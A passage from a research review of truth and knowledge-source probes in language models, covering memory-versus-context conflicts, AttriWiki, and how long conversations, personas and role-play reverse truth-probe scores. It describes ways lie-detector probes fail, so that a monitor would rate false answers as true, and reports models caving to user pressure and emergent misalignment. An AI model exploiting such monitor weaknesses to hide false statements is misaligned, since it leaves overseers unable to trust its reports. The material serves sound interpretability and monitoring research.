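Some of the prompts included worked examples with wrong answers before the question. In a separate test on exam questions without passages, making three of the five examples wrong made almost no difference to the probes. This suggests that the probes tolerate careless examples, but the wrong answers were to other questions, so they did not contradict the model's memory about the question being asked.

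The news summaries are more informative, because the model is less likely to have learned the details of an article in training. If it hasn't, the probe can only succeed by using the article. But the true summaries came from one dataset and the false ones from another, so the probe may partly have picked up differences in how people or programs wrote them.

A probe could work well for both recalled facts and unfamiliar passages even if the model used two separate processes, one that retrieves a fact from the weights and one that compares the answer with the passage. If both move the activations along the same direction, a linear probe adds their effects and returns one number. That number alone doesn't establish which process the model relies on for its answer.

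### Asking the model for a verdict

The truth direction can change even when the prompt adds no evidence about the statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compares probes trained on bare statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France.", with probes trained on the same statements placed between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the two directions were almost orthogonal for simple facts. The directions found with different wordings of the request, such as asking for "true or false", were similar to one another.

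Control experiments suggest that the cue to answer is responsible for much of the change:

| Text before the statement | "Answer:" after it | Similarity to the bare-statement direction |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the following correct?" | No | High |
| "Read the following sentence." or random words | Yes | Low in most layers |
| "Is the following correct?" | Yes | Lowest |

The request to judge correctness barely changes the direction by itself, but it makes a difference when the probe reads the activations just before the model answers. Ending the prompt with a full stop instead of a colon had little effect.

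The request also made the directions for different tasks more alike. Probes trained on two-step sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" transferred only weakly to facts about cities without the request, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it. Prompts with irrelevant text in place of the question did not have this effect.

One explanation is that the model works out a verdict on the statement when asked for one, and represents it in much the same way for sums as for cities. Another is that the probe picks up the answer the model is about to give, which is "yes" or "no" for both. The verdict and the answer usually match, but they can differ when a model is told to write a particular answer, as in *How Context Shapes Truth*.

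A frozen probe can still work when the directions are nearly orthogonal, so measuring the angle between them is a poor substitute for testing the probe. Once the prompt asked for a verdict, probes trained on bare facts lost much of their accuracy in some layers but not all. Marks and Tegmark's two types of probe also classified about equally well while pointing in different directions.

A test of how a retrieved passage affects a truth probe should keep the request for an answer the same with and without the passage. Otherwise, a change in the probe's score could come from the format. Bao and colleagues trained the probe on bare statements and tested it on answers to questions, so the format changed along with the passage. A low score would therefore not have shown that the passage had misled the probe.

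## Probes that read which source an answer came from

Memory and context can both raise a truth probe's score, and the score does not show which of them did. A knowledge-source probe is a classifier meant to detect, from a model's activations, whether an answer came from memory or from the supplied context. It can only work if the two sources affect those activations differently.

### How memory and context reach the answer

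*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) summarises the usual account of how a model recalls a fact. When the prompt mentions a person or place, the feed-forward networks in the early and middle layers add stored information about it to the activations at its name. Attention heads, the units that make up each attention layer, then extract the requested detail and carry it to the position where the answer begins.

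The first of these steps is unnecessary when the information is in the prompt. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) found that fewer than 5 percent of attention heads are largely responsible for retrieving relevant information from a long prompt. Masking these heads had less effect when the model answered from its own knowledge than when it answered from the prompt.

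However, a head that favours memory in one kind of prompt can favour context in another. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) switched off individual heads in Gemma-2b while the prompt gave a false capital for a country. When the prompt made the claim in one sentence, they identified the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital. When a coherent paragraph supported the claim, individually removing two of those heads reduced that probability, by 13 and 17 percentage points.

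### Whether the two signals coexist

A truth probe can detect a remembered fact only if the model still recalls it after reading a passage that contradicts it. If the model represents both the remembered answer and the passage's answer, a probe might find the remembered one even when the model repeats the passage.

Some studies find that information from memory and information from context coexist in a model's activations. *Understanding Parametric and Contextual Knowledge Reconciliation within Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) used a probe that can test for any chosen entity in the activations. It found that information from the two sources moved between tokens through distinct sets of attention heads, and that conflicting information remained present across layers. When the sources agreed, their contributions built up from layer to layer. *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via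 Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (2025) also treats memory and context as two separate directions in activation space, so one can increase without the other decreasing.

Paraselli and colleagues found evidence of suppression in models that accept both text and images. Each prompt contained a false statement about a celebrity, building or artwork, then named or pictured the subject and asked about it. They kept only cases in which the model could identify the subject and had the true answer in memory. Most of the models answered from memory more often when the subject was pictured than when it was named. When asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B gave the remembered answer 2 percent of the time for named buildings and 83 percent for pictured ones. The gap was much smaller on many other questions, and Gemma-3-27B showed almost no gap.

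To find the cause, they prevented the tokens of the subject's name from attending to the false statement, which shifted the model strongly towards the remembered answer. Most of this shift disappeared when they also replaced the feed-forward outputs at the name with those from an ordinary run. This is good causal evidence that the false statement normally influences the answer by reducing what the feed-forward layers recall. Blocking attention made little difference when the subject was shown in a picture, probably because the model takes longer to identify a pictured subject and the suppression comes too late.

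These results are compatible if the suppression is partial. Paraselli and colleagues measured

log P(remembered answer) − log P(answer in the prompt),

which shows how strongly the model prefers one answer, not whether the other has vanished from the activations. But partial suppression would already complicate the simple formula s = a·M + b·C for a truth probe's score. The weight a, which expresses the influence of memory, could shrink when the context contradicts it. A weak memory signal in a conflict prompt would then be poor evidence that the model never knew the fact.

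### What decides which source wins

Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models with prompts such as one that says the capital of Poland is London and then asks for Poland's capital. Larger models tended to give the remembered answer more often. Just over half of the models also gave it more often for countries that appear more often in text, but the largest model, Qwen3-32B, did not show this effect. Some small models followed the prompt because they had not memorized the answer. Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters could not name any of the authors in one set of questions, even without a false statement in the prompt.

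Post-training had no consistent effect. It raised the share of remembered answers by 21 percentage points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models and lowered it by 13 points in Qwen3. Pandere and colleagues had found that tuning made models, including an earlier Qwen model, less likely to follow a short false sentence. The decrease in Qwen3 means that their finding does not extend to every model family.

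Small changes to the prompt had a large effect on which source the answer came from. In Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with "Of course, the capital of [country] is" changed the share of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, putting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised the share of answers that followed the statement from 29 to 93 percent. In several other models, the same kind of filler lowered that share.

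Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested more recent models on 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted a false statement 99 percent of the time when the statement came before the question, but 85 percent of the time when the model had already answered from memory, correctly or not. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 98 and 84 percent. The follow-up message with the false statement also included a warning that a new source disagreed, which may explain part of the drop.

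After the models had given their own answer, they were less likely to accept false statements about popular subjects than about less popular ones. Llama 4 Maverick accepted 85 percent of false statements about the least popular subjects and 54 percent about the most popular. Instructions made an even larger difference. All five models almost always followed the false statement when told to rely only on the document, but when told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6 and 71 percent of the time, depending on the model. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze had criticised earlier work for assuming that every task should rely on the passage provided.

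How often a fact changes matters, as well as its popularity. Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, reports that manipulated passages changed models' answers more easily for facts that never change than for facts that change regularly, which is the reverse of what a user would want.

The training data may explain some of this behavior. *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge* (2025) trained models on controlled data and found that the models learned to use both sources robustly only when the documents repeated information, contained a moderate amount of inconsistency, and mentioned some facts much more often than others.

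A probe trained to predict which source the model will use might instead learn to detect one of these factors. For example, it could detect that a subject is famous and predict that the model will answer from memory.

### The first conflict and source probes

In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect both whether the prompt contradicts the model's memory and which source the model will follow. To test conflict detection, they gave Llama3-8B questions with a passage that either supported or contradicted the answer the model had given without a passage. A logistic probe on the last token of the prompt did no better than chance in the early layers but reached about 90 percent accuracy around layers 13 and 14.

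Zhao and colleagues then took only the prompts with contradicting passages and trained another probe to predict whether the answer would follow the passage or memory. Its performance peaked at layer 16. They suggest that the model detects a conflict before choosing a source. A gap of two or three layers between the two probes' peaks is weak evidence for that order, because a probe's peak shows where information is easiest to read, not where the model uses it.

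The conflict probe could also have succeeded by detecting inconsistencies within the passage, without detecting that the passage contradicts the model's own answer. The main dataset, NQSwap, creates contradictions by replacing the answer in a real passage with another name. As Jeripity Venkata points out, the rest of the passage still fits the original answer. For example, a passage that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome may still mention the Seine.

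In a companion paper, *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024) changed which source models used by editing a small set of internal features. In Gemma2-9B, they edited fewer than 0.05 percent of the features in six layers. The activations therefore contain information that affects the choice of source, as well as information that merely predicts it. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) applied steering to conflicts in code generation, where it improved success by at most 12.6 percent over a random baseline.

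In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) defined a model's memory (M) without regard to what is true in the world (W). If a model completed "Paris is the capital of" with "Italy", they counted "Italy" as its remembered answer. This avoids the common mistake of treating only correct answers as evidence of memory.

They then wrote prompts that contradicted the remembered answer, such as "Elvis Presley is a citizen of Japan", followed by a request to complete the same sentence. They chose false answers to which the model assigned a very low probability, so that it would probably not produce them from memory. They labelled a response "context" if it repeated the false answer and "memory" if it gave the remembered one, and discarded the rest.

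To test whether the probes generalised to new kinds of facts, Tighidet and colleagues trained them on some groups of relations, such as religion and employment, and tested them on another. Both sets contained equal numbers of memory and context answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The best probe was right 87 percent of the time. It read layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B at the words in the request that state the relation, such as "is a citizen of".

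This is a fairly strong result for such varied facts, but it is the best of many combinations of models, layers and tokens. Answers from memory were also rare, so the researchers discarded most of the context answers to balance the classes. Accuracy varied with the random sample of context answers they kept, with a standard deviation of up to 11 points.

### Source and conflict resolution

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object that these experiments confuse where an answer came from with how the model resolved a conflict. In a conflict prompt, both sources are available, and the label records which one the model followed. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting whatever led the model to follow one source over the other, such as strong knowledge of the subject or an implausible claim in the prompt.

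The results of Tighidet and colleagues give some reason to suspect that the probes detect how well the model knows a subject rather than which source its answer came from. The subjects of answers from memory appeared more often in a large collection of training text than those of answers from context. The probes could also predict the source from activations at the false answer, before the model had read the request. The model had not yet retrieved an answer at that point, but its activations could already show how well it knew the subject.

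As a control, Tighidet and colleagues tested probes on the first token of the prompt, where accuracy was about 50 percent. This shows that the probes had not found arbitrary patterns, but it does not rule out that they detected the model's familiarity with the subject, because the activation at a first token such as "The" in "The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention" has no information about the rest of the name.

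Conflict prompts also leave out the ordinary case where memory and context agree. In that case, the answer doesn't show which source the model used, so it can't serve as a label. Augenstein notes that conflicts are rare in text that real systems retrieve, so a probe trained only on conflicts would mostly run on prompts unlike its training data.

### How AttriWiki separates the sources

Brink and colleagues designed a dataset, AttriWiki, in which only one source can supply each answer. They built a separate version for each of three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, because each model remembers different facts.

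1. They sampled 20,000 Wikipedia pages and had GPT-4o mini, a model from OpenAI, select up to three names from each passage.
2. They tested whether the target model could supply each name without seeing it, using a short dialogue, a direct question and an unfinished passage. If the model succeeded in any of the three tests, they counted the name as known.
3. For a known name, they removed every mention of it from the passage, so the model had to use its memory.
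4. For an unknown name, they left it in the passage, so the model had to use the context. They removed a different name, because otherwise only the memory examples would contain deletions.
5. They ended each passage with a cue such as "The [description] is called" and recorded the model's activations as it completed the sentence.

This produced between 24,000 and 27,000 examples per model. No Wikipedia article appeared in both the training and the test data.

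The texts could still reveal the source. Names a model knows tend to come from passages with broader vocabulary, such as "countries", while unknown names come with more specific phrases, such as "born in". Brink and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on the passages alone. These scored between 0.65 and 0.68 in macro-F1, a measure that averages performance over the two classes. For each class,

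F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of the classifier's positive labels that are correct and recall is the share of true members of the class that it finds. Random guessing would score about 0.5, so the wording helps but does not come close to explaining the probe's results.

The simplest probe was a logistic classifier on the last layer. A second linear probe first combined all the layers,

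h̄ = Σ αₗhₗ

p(memory) = σ(wᵀh̄ + b),

where hₗ is the activation vector at layer l, and training determines the weights αₗ as well as w and b. A third probe replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network. The table gives the range of macro-F1 scores across the three models.

| Probe | At the first generated token | At the last token of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last layer only | 0.84 | 0.85–0.90 |
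| Linear, all layers combined | 0.91–0.92 | 0.94–0.96 |
| Small neural network, all layers combined | 0.92–0.93 | 0.95–0.96 |

The neural network added very little, so a linear probe can read most of the information that separates the sources. Combining the layers helped more, and the combined linear probe put most of its weight on the middle and upper-middle layers, in line with the earlier conflict probes.

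### Transfer to other questions

Brink and colleagues next applied the combined linear probe, without retraining, to questions from SQuAD and WebQuestions. SQuAD provides a passage containing the answer, and they kept only questions that the model could not answer without the passage. WebQuestions provides no passage, so the model has to answer from memory. Accuracy ranged from 92 to nearly 100 percent.

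These scores look better than they are, because a classifier that only checked whether the prompt contained a passage would be right every time. To rule out this shortcut, Brink and colleagues paired irrelevant passages with SQuAD questions that the model could answer from memory. The probe still attributed 92 percent of the answers to memory. Some of the other 8 percent may really have come from the passage, since Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found that even irrelevant context can lead models to suppress what they know (*Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*).

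The probe also worked on Tighidet and colleagues' conflict prompts, although AttriWiki contains no conflicts. It scored between 0.77 and 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the probes trained on conflicts. It did poorly on facts about companies and their products, scoring between 0.37 and 0.63. Brink and colleagues attribute this to AttriWiki's lack of facts about product ownership.

They conclude that training without conflicts is preferable, but the comparison is not quite fair because the two probes read different tokens. Theirs reads the first generated token, which almost always begins the answer, while Tighidet and colleagues' probe reads the last token of the prompt. In a conflict prompt, the context answer appears in the text and the remembered answer usually does not, so once the answer has begun, a probe could often identify its source by detecting a repeated word. A fairer comparison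 would use the same token for both training methods.

### Whether the answer is visible in the prompt

Repetition is also the most serious alternative explanation for the AttriWiki results. The answer appears in the prompt in every context example and in no memory example. The model also already knows the answer in the memory examples but not in the context examples. The training data therefore cannot distinguish a probe that detects the source from one that detects repetition or prior knowledge, just as bare statements cannot distinguish W from M.

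Two further tests on SQuAD help separate these possibilities. In one, the answer was in both the model's memory and a relevant passage. In the other, the passage was unrelated but contained the correct answer as a decoy.

| Test | Model knows the answer | Answer is in the prompt | Passage is relevant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant passage | Yes | No | No | 92% attributed to memory |
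| Decoy | Yes | Yes | No | 72% classified correctly |
| Both sources available | Yes | Yes | Yes | 87% attributed to context |

Prior knowledge can't explain the probes' verdicts, because the model knew the answer in all three tests and a probe for it would have given the same verdict each time. If memory counts as the correct source for decoy questions, adding the answer to an irrelevant passage lowered the linear probe's share of correct verdicts by about 20 points. The linear probe is therefore partly sensitive to repeated words, but it still distinguished most decoys from relevant passages. The neural network fell to 54 percent, close to guessing, so it seems to have relied on repetition much more.

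The labels for the decoys are less certain than those in AttriWiki. A model that knows an answer and also sees it in the prompt could use its memory, the prompt or both. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) found attention heads that process context even when the prompt contains no conflict, so an unrelated passage might still influence the answer. Some of the probe's apparent errors could therefore be correct readings of the source the model used.

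The same problem affects the test with both sources available. The 87 percent figure is plausible, because models readily follow a passage, but it comes from the probe itself. Removing the passage would show whether the model can answer from memory, but not whether it did so when it had the passage. Changing the answer in the passage would show which source the model follows when the two conflict, but AttriWiki was meant to avoid that question.

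An intervention like the one by Paraselli and colleagues could check the probe independently. Researchers could leave the text unchanged, prevent the answer position from attending to the passage, and measure how much the probability of the answer falls. If the probe works, the probability should fall more for answers that the probe attributes to context.

### Errors from using the wrong source

Brink and colleagues also tested whether answers from the wrong source are more often incorrect. The right source was memory when the model knew the answer but was given an irrelevant passage, and context when it did not know the answer and was given the original passage. They used the probe's output to determine which source the model had used.

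The model's error rate rose by up to about 70 percent when it relied on an irrelevant passage, and by about 30 percent when it relied on memory but needed the passage. These increases are relative, so if 20 of every 100 answers from the right source were wrong, a 70 percent increase would mean 34 wrong answers.

The smaller figure, an increase of 30 percent, is surprising because the model had failed these questions without the passage, so nearly all answers that came from memory should be wrong. If they were, about 77 percent of the answers attributed to context would also have been wrong, even though the passage contained the correct answer. The probe may instead have attributed some correct answers from the passage to memory. Strict scoring could also have contributed, since it rejected "smaller" where the expected answer was "smaller houses".

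Even a perfect source probe would miss many errors, because a model can use the source the user intended and still be wrong. It can recall something false, misread a relevant passage, or copy a passage that is wrong.

### Adding a truth probe

Researchers could use a source probe to help interpret a truth probe's results, and vice versa, much as psychologists test separately whether people recognise an item and whether they remember where it came from. The table assumes that both probes are accurate and that the truth probe's score reflects what the model represents as true, whatever the reason.

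| Truth probe | Source probe | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| True | Memory | The model recalls the answer and represents it as true |
| True | Context | The prompt supplied the answer, and the model represents it as true |
| False | Context | The model repeats the prompt without representing the answer as true |
| False | Memory | The model gives a stored answer that it represents as false, or one of the probes is wrong |

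For example, if a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model agrees, a source probe would attribute the answer to context whether the claim had persuaded the model or the model was just going along with the user. A truth probe might distinguish these cases, but not if it responds to any claim in the prompt, because it would then give both a high score. The source probe could then only indicate that the high score may reflect the user's claim. Scoring the same answer without the user's claim would show whether the model's memory supports it.

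AttriWiki alone cannot show that source and truth have separate directions. The pipeline checks the model's completion for the expected name, so nearly all the answers should be correct. Probe A from the worked example gives memory a weight of 3 and context a weight of 1, so a true answer scores +3 if supported only by memory and +1 if supported only by context. A threshold of +2 along the truth direction would separate the two sources perfectly. It would fail if the data included false answers, because an answer contradicted only by memory scores −3 and one contradicted only by context scores −1, which puts both on the "context" side.

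A proper test of a source probe needs true and false answers from both memory and context, like the test of truth probes modelled on Begg's experiment. Tighidet and colleagues' definition of memory includes facts the model has learned wrongly, which could supply the false answers from memory. False passages about unfamiliar subjects could supply the false answers from context. Researchers could then calculate the probe's AUROC separately for true and false answers. If the probe could still distinguish memory from context within each group, it would be reading more than the truth score.

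Neither Brink and colleagues nor Tighidet and colleagues tested a truth probe on the same activations. Their experiments show that a model's activations often reveal the source of an answer, but the experiments do not show whether this information would correct a truth probe's mistakes.

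## Long conversations and assumed roles

In a long conversation, much of the supplied context consists of the model's own earlier replies. If those replies assert something false, the prompt for the next question includes the model's apparent endorsement of the falsehood. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) followed a truth probe through such conversations. They found that its scores reversed on questions about the conversation's topic but mostly held for unrelated facts.

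### The questions and the margin score

A language model wrote yes-no questions, then rewrote each one so that the opposite answer was correct. The researchers removed ambiguous questions by hand and balanced the sets so that "yes" is right as often as "no". Generic questions cover basic science, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and the model's identity, such as "Are you a large language model?" Topical questions cover the conversation's subject.

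The researchers put each question at the end of the conversation twice, once with "Yes" as the model's reply and once with "No". A logistic probe, fitted on generic questions, reads the activations at that one word, so it can also score the answer the model would not have given. If φ(q, a) is the probe's raw score for answer a to question q, with a⁺ for the correct answer and a⁻ for the wrong one, then

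margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)],

summed over the questions. Suppose the correct answer scores 2 and the wrong one −1, which adds 3 to the margin. If a conversation lowers both scores by 4, the question still adds 3. If the two scores trade places, it adds −3. A negative margin therefore means that the probe mostly favours the wrong answers, like an AUROC below 0.5.

### Opposite day

The researchers first tried a probe fitted on questions with no preceding text. They tested it after a short script in which the user says it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. In the script, the model replies that today is not opposite day, so it will not give opposite answers. Two examples follow, including one where the model says that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun.

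The probe's margin shrank after the announcement and turned negative after the examples. Gemma 3 27B, the main model in these experiments, also changed its answers, and its accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 percent.

The rules of a game don't provide evidence about the sun, so the reversal suggested that the probe was tracking the answer the model was supposed to give. In ordinary prompts, that is usually the true answer, because post-training rewards factual replies.

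Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data and kept the factual labels. A probe that follows the expected answer gets these items wrong, so fitting favours a direction that ranks the true answer higher with and without the game. However, the script never makes a false claim about the question that comes after it, so even the new training data do not penalise a probe for following claims made earlier in a conversation.

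### Two replayed conversations

The researchers replayed two conversations to Gemma as if it had written the model's side. One was a published exchange about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras, which some Indian traditions regard as energy centres in the body, and eventually calls itself a god. The table shows how often Gemma answered correctly.

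| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

The probe's scores followed a similar pattern. In both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed positive and the margin for topical questions became negative. The researchers chose the layer partly by how well the probe handled generic questions in these same conversations, which favours stability on those questions. But the contrast also appeared in the other layers where the probe could read truth reliably.

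The chakra result is clearer than the consciousness result, because the "correct" answers about consciousness assume that the model has no subjective experiences, which some people dispute. Guessing would get half of the chakra questions right, so a score of zero means Gemma answered every question wrong. The probe's ranking had also reversed, so a monitor that relied on the probe would have tended to classify these answers as true.

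Fitting the probe without the opposite-day examples gave similar reversals. Either the problem in these conversations goes beyond following the expected answer, or one short script was too narrow to remove it. CCS, which needs no labels, was even less reliable. After long conversations, its directions often did worse than chance even on generic questions.

To check whether the replay mattered, the researchers sent Gemma the user's messages from the consciousness conversation and let it write its own replies. The scores reversed in much the same way, though the researchers tried this with only one conversation.

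Model size made more difference. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed the same pattern somewhat more weakly, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed, perhaps because it makes less use of a long context. Qwen3 14B reversed on opposite day, but it answered the consciousness questions at chance even with no conversation, so there was no baseline for the longer test.

### Debates, stories and corrections

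In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the probe's scores swung depending on which side the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign of role-play. The swings also match whose argument came last, so the probe may partly have followed the most recent message.

Explicit fiction had much less effect. When the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model supplied one about a civilisation inside the sun, the scores for questions about it barely moved. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma moved the scores somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did. The probe was therefore responding to more than the mention of a claim, though mention alone might explain its response to the denied picture descriptions.

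A single exchange could also partly undo a reversal. At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers added a scripted exchange in which the user says the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to review its replies, and the model criticises them. The chakra margin moved a long way back towards the correct answers but did not become positive.

The researchers note that they tested few conversations, because each needs its own questions. They also read the activations after the answer, which makes it hard to show that these activations cause anything. Asking the question may also change the role the model is playing. In a separate experiment, they shifted the activations just before the answer, along a direction that made Gemma answer "yes" more often with no preceding conversation. After the chakra conversation, the same shift made it answer "no" more often, but after the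 consciousness conversation the effect did not reverse. They have not established the mechanism behind any of these changes.

### Changes in stated views and actions

Larger models also change their answers as context builds up. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their view on an issue, gave them a task, and then asked again. They also had the models choose between tools whose use implied a position. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7 percent of its stated views and 40.6 percent of its actions. Stated views shifted early in persuasive conversations, while actions kept changing as the conversations went on.

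Reading could have a similar effect, even when no one argued with the model. Grok 4 changed 27.2 percent of its stated political views after reading long texts on political subjects. GPT-5 changed 13.5 percent after reading but only 1.7 percent after doing its own web research, so asking the same questions again does not explain the larger shifts.

To find out which passages were responsible for the shift, Geng and colleagues blanked out up to 200 of the sentences most similar in meaning to each survey topic. With conservative texts, Grok 4 changed its view in 90 percent of the cases in this smaller test before any deletions, and in 83 to 90 percent after most of the deletions. The shift therefore does not seem to depend on a few relevant arguments, but the search may have missed some relevant sentences because it measured only similarity in meaning.

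These questions have no agreed answers, so a change of view is not necessarily an error. Because the study did not examine the models' activations, it also leaves open whether the models had revised an internal assessment or were continuing in the style of the text they had just read.

### Role or changed judgement

The second possibility draws on an idea in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022). To continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that…", a model has to predict what someone who believes rutabagas are sentient would say next. The context narrows down what a hypothetical author believes, but the model need not share those beliefs.

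On this reading, a reversed truth probe tracks what is true according to the current speaker, while other activations still carry a different assessment based on the model's stored knowledge. Alternatively, the model's own assessment may have changed. In that case, the weights still hold the original fact, but the model no longer uses it to assess the claim when this conversation is in the prompt.

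The scores could swing back under either reading, because neither involves a change to the weights. The readings differ in what should happen while the model still maintains the false claim. If the model is playing a role, a suitable probe should find its original assessment alongside the role's, and the model should drop the claim fairly easily when challenged.

Lampinen and colleagues favour the interpretation that the model is playing a role, partly because replayed and live conversations had similar effects. This similarity is weak evidence, since a persuasive script could change a model's judgement whether or not the model wrote it.

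Earlier work shows that a model can represent two points of view at once. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, gave Mistral-7B short stories in which a character may miss an important event. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps the oat milk for almond milk. The statement "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" is true in the story, but Noor believes it only if she saw the swap.

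In one study, researchers trained separate linear probes on the outputs of individual attention heads to predict what is true in a story and what a character believes. Probes on many heads could predict what was true. For the character's belief, probes on most heads did no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80 percent accuracy. For some heads, a single four-way probe could predict both labels together.

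Shifting activations along the four-way probe's direction for "the character believes it, but it is false" raised accuracy on questions about mistaken characters from 33 to 66 percent. Shifting them along a random direction left it at 33 percent. Shifting along the probe's direction also lowered accuracy on characters with correct beliefs from 95 to 85 percent.

Both labels in this experiment depend on the story, which is supplied context, so the result does not separate the model's memory from context. Following a character in the third person may also differ from speaking as that character.

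### Historical characters

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, from June 2026, tests models that speak as characters with outdated beliefs. Its main experiments use Llama 3.3 70B and 15 characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and an unnamed Athenian chronicler. "Era-believed" statements, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, are false today, but the character would have accepted them. "Era-false" statements are false claims on similar topics that the character would also have rejected.

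The study induces the characters in four ways:

- A system prompt describes the character's identity, period, style and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers give biographical facts in the first person without naming the character.
- Fine-tuning uses 300 answers written in character.
- Open Character Training, a longer procedure, trains the model on a written description of the character's voice and worldview, then on self-descriptions in character.

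The main measure is the change in the probe's score for era-believed statements minus the change for era-false ones. On Llama, this gap was 0.86 with a system prompt, 0.46 with biographical facts, 0.93 after fine-tuning and 0.56 after Open Character Training. On the smaller Qwen3 8B, facts about other people or from Wikipedia produced no positive gap, so the effect in that model depended on the particular character.

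A positive gap does not mean that the character's beliefs came to look true. After fine-tuning, it arose mainly because the era-false statements scored lower. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, fine-tuning raised era-believed statements by only 0.05. (One breakdown has every category falling under prompting and fine-tuning, with era-believed statements falling least. It comes from layer 30, where the same paper finds that the Llama probe does no better than chance on text in chat format.)

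Challenging the models produced a similar result. The researchers had each model assert a claim in character, then told it that many experts disagree and asked whether it was sure. The fine-tuned Llama defended 65 percent of the true statements that were accepted in the character's era, but only 14 percent of the false statements accepted then. It often backed down without leaving the role. The model could still distinguish the character's mistaken beliefs from the correct ones, as the role reading predicts.

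Deeper training narrowed this difference. After Open Character Training, Llama defended 62 percent of the era's false beliefs and reasoned from them 70 percent of the time. For comparison, the study also trained models on bad medical advice, which can cause misalignment in unrelated areas, known as emergent misalignment. In Llama, this training raised the scores of false statements that denied or endorsed historical atrocities by 0.28. "Role-play" therefore varies a good deal in depth, though these two kinds of training change the model's weights and so are closer to implanting facts than to a conversation.

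### Finding the assistant's answer under a persona

The study of historical characters placed its statements in the user's turn, so the models had not necessarily made these claims. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) instead used answers that the models wrote while playing 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The study kept only questions that the model answered correctly as an ordinary assistant.

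In their stricter test, the persona's false answer and the assistant's true one both follow the same persona prompt, so a probe cannot distinguish them by the prompt alone. On Gemma 3 27B, the model in the chakra experiment, a probe trained on plain facts in chat format had an AUROC of 0.67. Also training the probe on questions with instructions to give the wrong answer, similar to the opposite-day examples, raised this to 0.90. The model's activations still contained the assistant's answer, but a probe trained on the usual data did not read it well.

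A smaller test separates the persona's opinion from its instructions. The prompt says that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, and that the reply may agree or disagree with her. The plain-fact probe had an AUROC of 0 on Gemma 3, meaning it always ranked Nora's answer above the correct one. The version with the extra training scored 0.999.

This supports the role reading for personas set by a short prompt. The result is less certain for fictional worlds, since the improved probe's AUROC fell to 0.69 for the wizard. The experiments cover only single exchanges, and von Klinski and colleagues leave long conversations to later work.

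It is therefore still unclear why opposite-day training did not prevent the reversal in the chakra conversation. One possible reason is that Lampinen and colleagues applied their probe to the word "Yes" or "No". In Llama 3.3 70B, moving a plain-fact probe from the last word of the answer to the marker that ends the turn raised its AUROC in the stricter test from 0.61 to 0.90.

### Whether the right answer comes back

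A model's later answers also test whether it can still use what it knows. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) began with questions that a model answered correctly in two wordings. A user then pressed a false answer on the model for up to four turns. Once the model accepted it, the researchers asked the question again, with either the original conversation or an edited version in context.

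Two small models accepted the false answer almost equally often but differed greatly in how often they recovered. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B went along with the user for a turn, then returned to the correct answer in all 62 cases, with the whole exchange still in its prompt. Llama 3.2 3B returned to it in only 24 of 300 cases and rarely recovered unless the context changed.

In a more closely controlled test, the researchers asked the Llama model to answer from its own knowledge and disregard earlier claims. It was correct in 16 of 46 cases with the full conversation and in 42 of 46 when a neutral exchange replaced it. The fact was clearly still in the weights, as both readings imply. But explicitly asking for the model's own knowledge usually failed while the conversation remained, which counts against a pure role reading.

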